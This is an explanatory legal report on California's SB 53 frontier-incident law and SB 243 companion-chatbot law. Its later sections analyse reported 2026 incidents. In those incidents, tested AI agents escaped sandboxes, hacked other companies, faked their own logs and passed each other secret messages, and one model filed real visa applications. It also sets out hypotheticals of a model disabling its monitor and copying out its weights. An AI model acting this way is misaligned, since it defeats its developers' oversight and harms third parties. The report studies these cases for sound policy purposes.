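# California's two AI reporting laws of 2025: SB 53 on frontier incidents and SB 243 on companion chatbots

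## The two laws and the companies they cover

In autumn 2025 California enacted two laws that require AI companies to report to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September and SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, on 13 October. Both took effect on 1 January 2026. Under SB 53, developers of the most powerful AI models must report a "critical safety incident", such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster and security agency, within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents should be very rare and may never happen. Under SB 243, companies that offer chatbots able to keep up a relationship with a user must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline, which a busy chatbot service may do many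 times a day. They report to the Office of Suicide Prevention (OSP), part of the Department of Public Health.

Besides incident reporting, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The largest must also send OES regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they disclose a serious danger. A separate part calls for a plan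 for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the state budgets for it.

SB 243 also imposes duties beyond its yearly report. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human. It may not let the chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. That protocol must include a crisis referral, a notice that directs a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a hotline or similar service, and the company must publish details of the protocol. For users it knows to be minors, the company must also disclose that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The lawyers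 Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that it repeals these three duties toward minors and replaces them with a much longer list of child-safety duties, most of them in force from 1 July 2027. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) amends only the section of SB 243 that held the duties toward minors, so the yearly report to OSP is unchanged.

On 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled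 out models by their size and cost, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous. He then convened a group of academics and other experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as an attempt to carry out those recommendations. It said the bill was much narrower than SB 1047 and relied on transparency.

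Teenage suicides prompted SB 243. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and testified for the bill at several hearings, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author. The family settled the case in January 2026. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature in August 2025 after learning of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose suicidal thoughts ChatGPT had allegedly validated. *AB 1988* (2026), a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists ten suicides from 2023 to 2025 in which a chatbot allegedly played a part. The list is based on lawsuits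 and press reports and does not establish that chatbots caused the deaths.

The two laws reflect a dispute about what AI policy should address first. Some people put present harms first because chatbots, biased decision systems and disinformation already hurt identifiable people, and they think worry about hypothetical disasters draws effort away from those harms. Others put catastrophic risk first because one AI-assisted biological attack could kill more people than all of those harms together, and they think a government that waits for proof would act too late. Critics of SB 53 raised a concern of the first kind when they told CalMatters, a news organization that covers California politics, that the law's idea of catastrophe leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. In his veto message, Newsom pointed to more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific,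 known risks", but he also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed one law of each kind, and *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (California Governor's Office, 2025) listed both in the same package.

### Who is a frontier developer

SB 53 covers developers that train AI models with very large amounts of computing power. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion, integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing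 power on it. Because the law counts intended computing power, it covers a company as soon as it starts a sufficiently large training run, well before the company has a product to sell.

The total includes computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and then 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but together they come to 1.1 × 10^26, so the company is a frontier developer. Without this rule, a developer could avoid the law by splitting its training into stages. Computing used to run a finished model for customers does not count.

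SB 53 does not expressly address companies that build on somebody else's model. A startup might download a freely available model, whose maker used 2 × 10^26 operations to train it, and fine-tune it with another 10^23. The result is plausibly still a frontier model, since the total includes the original training run. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing that the person "has used, or intends to use", and the startup has used a thousandth of the threshold. The more natural reading is that the startup has no obligations under SB 53.

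Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that the first model in its dataset to cross SB 53's training-compute threshold was Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025. Extrapolating from the trend, it projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number of developers will be smaller, since one company can release several of these models. All of these figures are outside estimates. According to a legal commentary published on JD Supra when the law was new, few companies had publicly disclosed training at this scale, so an outsider often cannot tell for certain which companies must report.

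Under a second test, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it, so a small laboratory inside a high-revenue group counts as large. Revenue from any business counts, not only AI, and profit is irrelevant. A company's status can change from year to year. For example, a laboratory that takes in $400 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027 becomes large in 2028.

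Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must do the following:

- report critical safety incidents to OES;
- publish a basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, covering matters such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions;
- refrain from materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models;
- leave employees who work on these risks free to disclose serious dangers, and inform them of their rights.

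Only large frontier developers must publish a framework and follow it, add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report, run an anonymous channel for staff concerns, and send OES the summaries that cover internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law's civil penalties also apply only to large developers.

SB 53's revenue threshold applies to the framework requirement but not to incident reporting, a distinction that accounts of the law often blur. CalMatters, for example, reported that the law "only targets companies that make $500 million in annual revenue". The law firm O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes the distinction correctly. A young company with little revenue but a very large training budget must file the same incident report with OES as Google.

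Newsom objected to a threshold of this type in 2024, but SB 53 kept one. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, also objected, warning that a test based on computing could label harmless systems as risky and miss smaller models that are dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. The California Legislature conceded part of the point in the law's findings. It acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need further legislation, but it wanted to avoid burdening those companies for now. A computing test does have a practical advantage over a test of dangerousness, because a company can work out how much computing a training run will use before it starts but cannot know exactly what the model will be able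 to do until it exists.

SB 53 requires regular review of these definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department took public comments until the end of May 2026. It must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it. It must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify, which is relevant to the problem of undisclosed training runs. Any change would require the Legislature to amend the law. The review is unlikely to fully resolve Chamber of Progress's objection, because its stated aim is for "frontier model" to apply to models at the frontier of AI development. Even if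 the review achieved that aim, a small but dangerous model would stay outside the definition.

### What is a companion chatbot, and who operates one

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive and human-like responses, and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". It mentions human-seeming features and the ability to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions as ways of meeting those needs. The definition has no numerical test. A system need only be capable of meeting social needs, regardless of what its maker intended, how the maker advertises it or what most people use it for.

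SB 243 probably covers much more than the products people usually call companions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named Replika, Character and Nomi as services marketed for friendship, romance or similar needs, and added that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". Many of these systems speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. Eichen and Leong are a little more cautious. They say a general chatbot is likely to fall under the definition if it can recall a user's past interactions and can meet social needs when a user prompts it to.

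It is less clear whether a chatbot needs memory to be covered. New York enacted its own companion law earlier in 2025, and its definition refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and to send unprompted messages. California's definition mentions neither, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls it slightly broader for that reason. The two definitions will usually cover the same chatbots, since one that forgets everything is unlikely to sustain a relationship. They might differ on a service that builds no profile of its users but lets them reopen one long conversation for months. When a 2026 bill, AB 1988, used California's definition, the California Broadband & Video Association opposed that definition as too broad and recommended New York's.

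The law excludes three types of product, each on conditions:

- **Business and support bots.** The exclusion covers a bot used *only* for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. An airline's rebooking assistant qualifies. A general assistant that people use for spreadsheets in the morning and for comfort at night does not.
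- **Video game characters.** The bot must be limited to replies about the game and unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a dialogue on other unrelated topics.
- **Stand-alone voice assistants.** A smart speaker is outside the law as long as it does not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce output likely to elicit emotional responses. If its maker adds a more conversational model with a memory, the exclusion may lapse.

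SB 243's duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever "makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state". Many operators did not train the model they use, and the law does not require that they did. It sets no minimum number of users, revenue test or computing threshold, so as written, a single user in California is enough. SB 243 has no counterpart to SB 53's stated aim of sparing smaller companies. A later bill, Adam's Law, also has no size threshold, and American Innovators Network objected that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

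The definition of a platform may still exclude some small services. It describes a companion chatbot platform as one that lets a user engage with "companion chatbots", in the plural. In its analysis of AB 1988, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took this to mean that SB 243 applies only to platforms that offer multiple chatbots. If the committee is right, the operator of an app built around a single character owes no report. That is a lot to infer from one plural, and it fits poorly with the purpose of the law, since a user in crisis needs a referral just as much on an app with one character. Eichen and Leong mention no such limit. Adam's Law avoids the problem for its own duties by defining an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available, with no reference to a platform. But the yearly report to OSP remains under SB 243, so it is still unclear whether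 operators of single-character apps must file one.

### Three companies

SB 53 applies to companies based on the AI models they train, while SB 243 applies based on the chatbots they offer to the public. A company can therefore fall under both laws, only one, or neither.

OpenAI is the clearest candidate for coverage by both laws. It develops some of the most advanced models, and CalMatters named it, with Google, among the companies whose safety staff SB 53 protects. It also runs ChatGPT, a general chatbot that can remember its users, and SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025) listed it with Anthropic and Meta as an operator under SB 243. If a model deceived OpenAI's engineers to get around their monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have to report the deception to OES within 15 days of discovering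 it. If ChatGPT directed several thousand Californians to a suicide hotline that same week, OpenAI would include those referrals in the total it sends OSP the following year. Both laws say their duties add to those in other laws, so a report under one does not satisfy the other.

A hypothetical company with five employees rents access to another company's language model and offers a dozen characters for friendship and romance to a few thousand subscribers, some of them in California. SB 53 does not apply to it because it has trained nothing on the scale of 10^26 operations. SB 243 applies in full, so the company needs a protocol with crisis referrals, must publish details of it, and from July 2027 must send OSP its yearly count of referrals, even if the count is zero. If the company offered only one character, the committee's reading of "platform" would exempt it. If the supplier of the underlying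 model is a frontier developer, it must report any critical safety incident that pertains to its model, and the statute makes no exception for an incident that happens inside a customer's app. But the supplier does not make the companion app available to the public, so the app company must report the referrals.

The last example, also invented, is a laboratory that used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model for drug discovery and software engineering. It sells access only to businesses, and its revenue last year was $200 million. If the model is general enough to be a foundation model, the laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must report incidents to OES, including those that occur during internal use before any release. It must also publish the basic transparency report when it deploys the model, but it need not publish a framework. It offers no companion chatbot, so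 it has nothing to report to OSP. If a company with more than $500 million in revenue bought the laboratory, the combined revenue would make it a large frontier developer. If the laboratory released a consumer assistant that remembers its users and can hold a personal conversation, it would probably also become an operator under SB 243, starting with its first user in California.

### The two reporting duties in outline

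| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporter** | Any frontier developer | Any operator of a companion chatbot platform |
| **Trigger** | Discovery of a critical safety incident | The calendar; the report gives the number of crisis referrals and describes the operator's protocols |
| **Deadline** | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Once a year from 1 July 2027, with the count for the preceding calendar year |
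| **Recipient** | OES; for the 24-hour disclosure, an appropriate authority such as the police | OSP |
| **Publicity** | Individual reports exempt from public records requests; anonymized yearly summary to the Legislature and the governor from 1 January 2027 | OSP posts data from the reports on its website |

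## What counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and frontier developers must report an event only if it fits one of them. They are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The second and fourth depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is narrower than the phrase's ordinary meaning.

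### Catastrophic risk

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together toward the California Legislature's threshold of more than 50, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet it. The alternative threshold is more than $1 billion in property damage. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data may count, but lost share value does not, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). If a cyberattack by an AI model took $5 billion off a bank's market value but cost the bank only $200 million in stolen funds and repairs, the loss would not meet the threshold. Any fixed number gives odd results for cases just below it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a critique from the legal research institute LawAI, notes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently does not meet the threshold, while New York's whistleblower protections cover significant harm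 to even one person.

All of the harm must arise from a single incident. As LawAI points out, one model might threaten hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The law does not define where one incident ends and another begins. If a computer worm run by a model shut down 20 hospitals over three weeks and three patients died in each, the 60 deaths could count as one incident or 20. The rule clearly excludes harms that reach people one at a time, such as the suicides that prompted SB 243, however many there are.

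The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to somebody who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

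Human involvement does not matter for weapons, since a terrorist may direct the model at every step, but it matters a great deal for cyberattacks and other crimes. LawAI reads the definition as excluding any attack that a human directs a model to carry out, no matter how large. That is probably right for a hacker who works alongside the model. It is less certain for one who orders an attack on a power grid and then leaves the model alone for a week, because that hacker has directed the attack but hardly supervised it.

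Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers risks from information that is already publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a page from a toxicology textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk under SB 53, but a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. This exclusion is harder to apply when a model assembles scattered public facts into a working recipe, because the recipe itself may not be available elsewhere. The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as a lawful military strike planned with a model's help. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, if a model only formatted the manual for a chemical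 plant's control system and the system later failed, its developer would not have to report the failure.

### The four kinds of incident

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. An incident of this kind occurs when someone accesses, alters or copies the weights without authorization and at least one person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. If criminals copy a model's weights, remove its safeguards and use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies, the developer must report the incident. If a foreign intelligence service copies the same weights and nobody is harmed, the developer need not report it, although this would be one of the worst security failures an AI company could suffer. A theft becomes reportable only once someone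 is injured or killed, perhaps months later and out of the developer's sight.

Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized is the category closest to what most people would call a disaster. A model must have done one of the three listed things, and harm to people or property must have followed. If a model gave a group expert help with a nerve agent and the group killed 60 people in a train station, its developer would have to report it. The developer would not have to report a cyberattack that did $3 billion in damage if a criminal guided the model through it step by step, because a human supervised the attack.

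The law is less clear about whether the harm itself must exceed its figures. Suppose the nerve agent could have killed hundreds, but the group released it badly and killed 12. The deaths might count because they resulted from the same conduct that created the catastrophic risk. But a risk of more than 50 casualties has arguably not materialized until there are more than 50 casualties. This second reading seems more natural, and under it the developer would not have to report the 12 deaths.

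Loss of control has a much lower threshold for harm, since any death or bodily injury qualifies. If a model running a warehouse's robots kept them moving after staff ordered it to stop, and a robot broke a worker's arm, the developer would have to report the injury. If a model broke out of a test environment and entered another company's servers, but its developer shut it down before anyone was hurt, this category would not apply. Property damage alone does not qualify either. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of data without injuring anyone, the incident would fall outside this category and also below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

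SB 53 does not define "loss of control". On a broad reading, a developer loses control whenever its model does something the developer has tried to prevent. On a narrow reading, it loses control only when the model acts in a way that the developer or user cannot stop or correct. The difference could decide whether a developer must report an injury that follows from a single forbidden answer it could have blocked had it noticed.

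The deception category requires no harm at all, but an event must meet all of these conditions:

- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer. Lying to a customer does not count.
- It does so to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior.
- The way it does so demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

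For example, a model doing routine coding work inside a company might switch off the program that monitors it, forge log entries to hide the gap and copy its own weights to an outside server. The company would probably have to report this, even if engineers deleted the copy within the hour. If the model had instead switched off a dummy monitor that researchers built to test whether it would, the exclusion for evaluations would apply. The exclusion makes sense because developers would have a reason to test less if they had to report every successful test for deception. But it covers only evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception, so a developer could not safely rely on it if a model forged its logs during a test of its hacking skills.

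### Near misses and the developer's judgment

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Only the deception category can include one, because the other three require actual harm. Many near misses involve no deception of the developer. The recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued in September, mention several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons. If the police stop such an attempt before it hurts anybody, it is not a critical safety incident, even if a frontier model supplied expert-level help. The law's faster deadline for imminent danger applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so, as LawAI notes, some harm must usually have occurred before the developer has to warn of more.

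Even when a model deceives its developer, the duty to report depends on whether the episode demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The law gives no baseline for the increase and no way to measure it. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model will contribute to a catastrophe, then catches the model tampering with its logs and raises the estimate to 1 in 10,000. The estimated risk is ten times higher but still small, and safety teams could reasonably disagree about whether the increase is material. Few developers could produce such figures with any confidence. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page that leads to the state's reporting portal, links to the law but does not explain "materially increased."

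The developer first decides whether an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and often nobody else sees that decision. A developer that files a report must explain why the event qualifies, but it need not explain to OES a decision that an event does not qualify. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents. Members of the public can also report incidents, though they will rarely know what happened inside a laboratory. Employees are more likely to know, and according to LawAI, the law protects any employee who tells the authorities about a missing report, provided the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company should have filed one. An employee's suspicion may still be hard to prove. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state AI laws require developers to report incidents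 but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on which SB 53 builds, advocated an approach of "trust but verify", but for deception by a model, the state has so far had to rely mostly on trust.

### How high the threshold should be

The main argument for a high threshold is that false alarms can easily overwhelm a system for spotting rare dangers. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers notice 10,000 odd model behaviors in a year, of which ten are signs of serious danger. A loose rule that catches nine of those ten, along with 5% of the harmless behaviors, would produce about 509 reports, fewer than 2% of which would involve serious danger. A strict rule that catches five of the ten and 0.1% of the harmless behaviors would produce about 15 reports, a third of which would involve serious danger.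 OES must review every incident report from developers, and it can study 15 far more closely than 509, but the strict rule misses five dangers instead of one. Any rule for rare events involves a similar trade-off. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

A high threshold based on injury also gives companies a clearer duty, because a developer can usually establish whether somebody died but can argue indefinitely about whether a model's behavior was alarming. This clarity matters more because large developers face civil penalties if they fail to report. An analyst writing for the industry group Chamber of Progress objected that SB 53 punished missing paperwork and created "a compliance minefield without clear standards", according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could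 pose more risks*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that some incident categories were limited to cases of actual harm, and lists this among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that industry representatives still thought the definition of catastrophic risk was too broad. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the finished law for building rules around demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones.

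Harmful incidents are very rare, so counting them alone would provide little information for years. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of *r* per year, the probability of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*), which falls to 5% only when *rt* is about 3. A year without incidents is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to three a year. Even ten years without one would be compatible with an incident every three or four years. OES could go a long time without receiving a report and still not know whether the industry was safe or lucky. Near misses are more frequent and may share causes with later accidents, so they can reveal a problem earlier. But nobody yet knows which AI near misses are reliable warnings, which weakens the case for relying on them.

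SB 53's stated purpose supports requiring reports of some incidents that cause no injury. The Legislature wrote in its findings that incident reporting should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks" and help them respond when dangerous capabilities appear. A reporting trigger that mostly requires injury serves the second aim poorly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still unsure what rules to write, and concludes that California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

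Events in 2026 suggest that companies will not reliably volunteer this information. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked another company, an event that OES placed below the threshold. Other developers then quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Some apparently had not looked closely enough before. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from company disclosures, outside researchers, government evaluators and companies that the agents had breached, even though several jurisdictions already required incident reports.

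A very low reporting threshold would include events whose importance is hard to judge. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. SB 53 would not require a report, since nobody was injured and the model did not deceive its developer. A reviewer at OES might dismiss the episode as a clerical nuisance, but it might also be an early sign that models will turn to a real system when a simulated one breaks, which would matter much more if the real system controlled a power plant.

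Caseload is a lesser concern because few companies can be required to report. In January 2026 LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and even several times that number would be manageable if the reports on near misses were short. Vagueness is a more serious objection, but a law can drop the requirement of injury and still be precise about conduct. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), OpenAI proposed in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, with a trigger limited to conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That trigger would cover a model that breaks into another company's database, even if nobody is injured. It would probably exclude the visa applications, but it would also miss a foiled bioweapon attempt.

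On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations that include expanding safety incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations have not changed the law. The Department of Technology's yearly review may not take them up, because the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation, does not require the department to reconsider the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident.

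## The July 2026 test escapes and the SB 53 threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. This was the first public test of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. A senior OES official said the event fell below the reporting threshold. The event clearly does not fit three of the law's four kinds of incident, but it comes close to the fourth, deception of the developer. OpenAI later asked California for a stricter law, and Governor Newsom ordered a review that produced recommendations in November.

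### The incidents

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena 2026), a LawAI analysis, identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity but confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

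The intruding agents carried out more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and Hugging Face shut them out days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. According to *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay on failures to contain AI models, the agents read secret keys and an internal database, gained administrative control of two groups of servers, and reached five customer datasets connected to the test. They ran potentially destructive commands only in a mode that simulates the result. The attack injured nobody, and the essay puts the financial damage at some weeks of engineers' time.

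The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation in late August. Mission Local reports that they found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI let the investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess its safeguards or how well it had responded.

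OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. On 30 July it announced that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models had real access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the tests. The earliest case dated from April. Meta soon disclosed a similar event. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident from May in which agents had hijacked a German website.

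### What the state and the companies said

On 10 August two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for the Homeland Security Division of OES, told them that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local's report of his testimony includes no reasoning about the four kinds of incident. The office later said that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, but it did not identify which condition was missing. It is therefore unclear how the state reads the deception clause. Snow spoke more than two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings about faked logs.

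No company is publicly known to have filed an SB 53 report about these events, whether required or voluntary. A report could still exist, because the public cannot request individual filings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

The companies did tell others about the incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name OES. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the August hearing that her company had halted its testing, notified the organizations and asked an outside group to review the incidents, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). OpenAI also informed the European Union's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch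 (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that European law made the Hugging Face incident reportable, but warn that the law may not cover future incidents. If they are right, OpenAI had to tell a regulator in Brussels about an event that, on OES's reading, it did not have to report to California, where it has its headquarters.

Anthropic later told the federal government about the visa applications one of its models had submitted by mistake. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defense official in charge of designing the disclosure process, as Hoefer recounts. That process would run alongside SB 53 and would not change what OES receives.

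### Applying the four kinds of incident

The category for stolen or altered model weights does not fit the Hugging Face attack. The agents stole credentials and data from another company, and no public account describes anyone taking OpenAI's weights. Even if someone had taken them, the category would not apply because no one was injured.

Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized is a closer fit, because the agents' conduct resembles two items on the law's list. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But the weeks of engineering work cost far less than $1 billion. The looser reading accepts smaller harm from conduct that created a catastrophic risk, but it still requires showing that this attack could foreseeably have caused harm above the legal threshold. Control over the servers of a widely used platform could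 conceivably lead to large losses, but the agents were looking for test answers and did not carry out their destructive commands.

OpenAI probably lost control of its models, which acted against its intentions on the open internet for days. The victim of their attack stopped them before OpenAI knew what they had done. However, SB 53's loss-of-control category also requires a death or injury, and the attack caused neither.

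That leaves deception of the developer, which requires no harm. OpenAI's duty to report depended on whether a model had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Did the deception clause apply?

The faked logs are the best evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI, which relied on them to track the agents' activity during its test. The secret messages also helped the agents coordinate without OpenAI's knowledge. The models got around the sandbox, which OpenAI had left in place to keep them off the internet. *The Courtesy Regime* argues that they evaded no live control because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards itself, but the sandbox was a live control.

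The exception for evaluations probably does not cover OpenAI's test. It applies only to an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test the company was running. As Arnold and Llerena point out, OpenAI's test measured hacking skill in a controlled environment, and nothing suggests that its designers planned for an attack on a real company. An experiment at Anthropic in April is a better candidate for the exception. A researcher challenged an early version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back, which it did. But the model also found a way to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for, and whether the exception would cover that extra step is debatable.

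Someone arguing for a report could also say that the deception made a catastrophe more likely. Hundreds of agents worked together without human direction, and false logs make such a campaign harder to notice. If agents that behaved the same way attacked a power company, people could die because the attack was noticed late. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and the two occurred together in July.

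The strongest argument against a duty to report concerns this last condition. The clause applies only if the model deceives its developer *in a manner* that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. On a strict reading, the faked logs and secret messages must themselves demonstrate the danger, and the skill of the break-in does not count. Agents that hide their tracks while cheating on a test may be no more likely to kill 50 people than agents that cheat openly. Arnold and Llerena add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its actions potentially more consequential, so hacking skill alone cannot be enough. They consider the attack, which had a limited cost and injured no one, far from the mass harm described in the statute. OpenAI could also argue that it ran the test because it already suspected its models were capable hackers, so the result did not raise its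 estimate of the risk by much.

A second argument against reporting is that the models may not have been trying to deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the METR findings, that the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that public reports did not show whether the models had hidden their efforts. The faked logs weaken this argument considerably but do not refute it, because an agent might alter a log to improve its score without trying to defeat its developer's monitoring.

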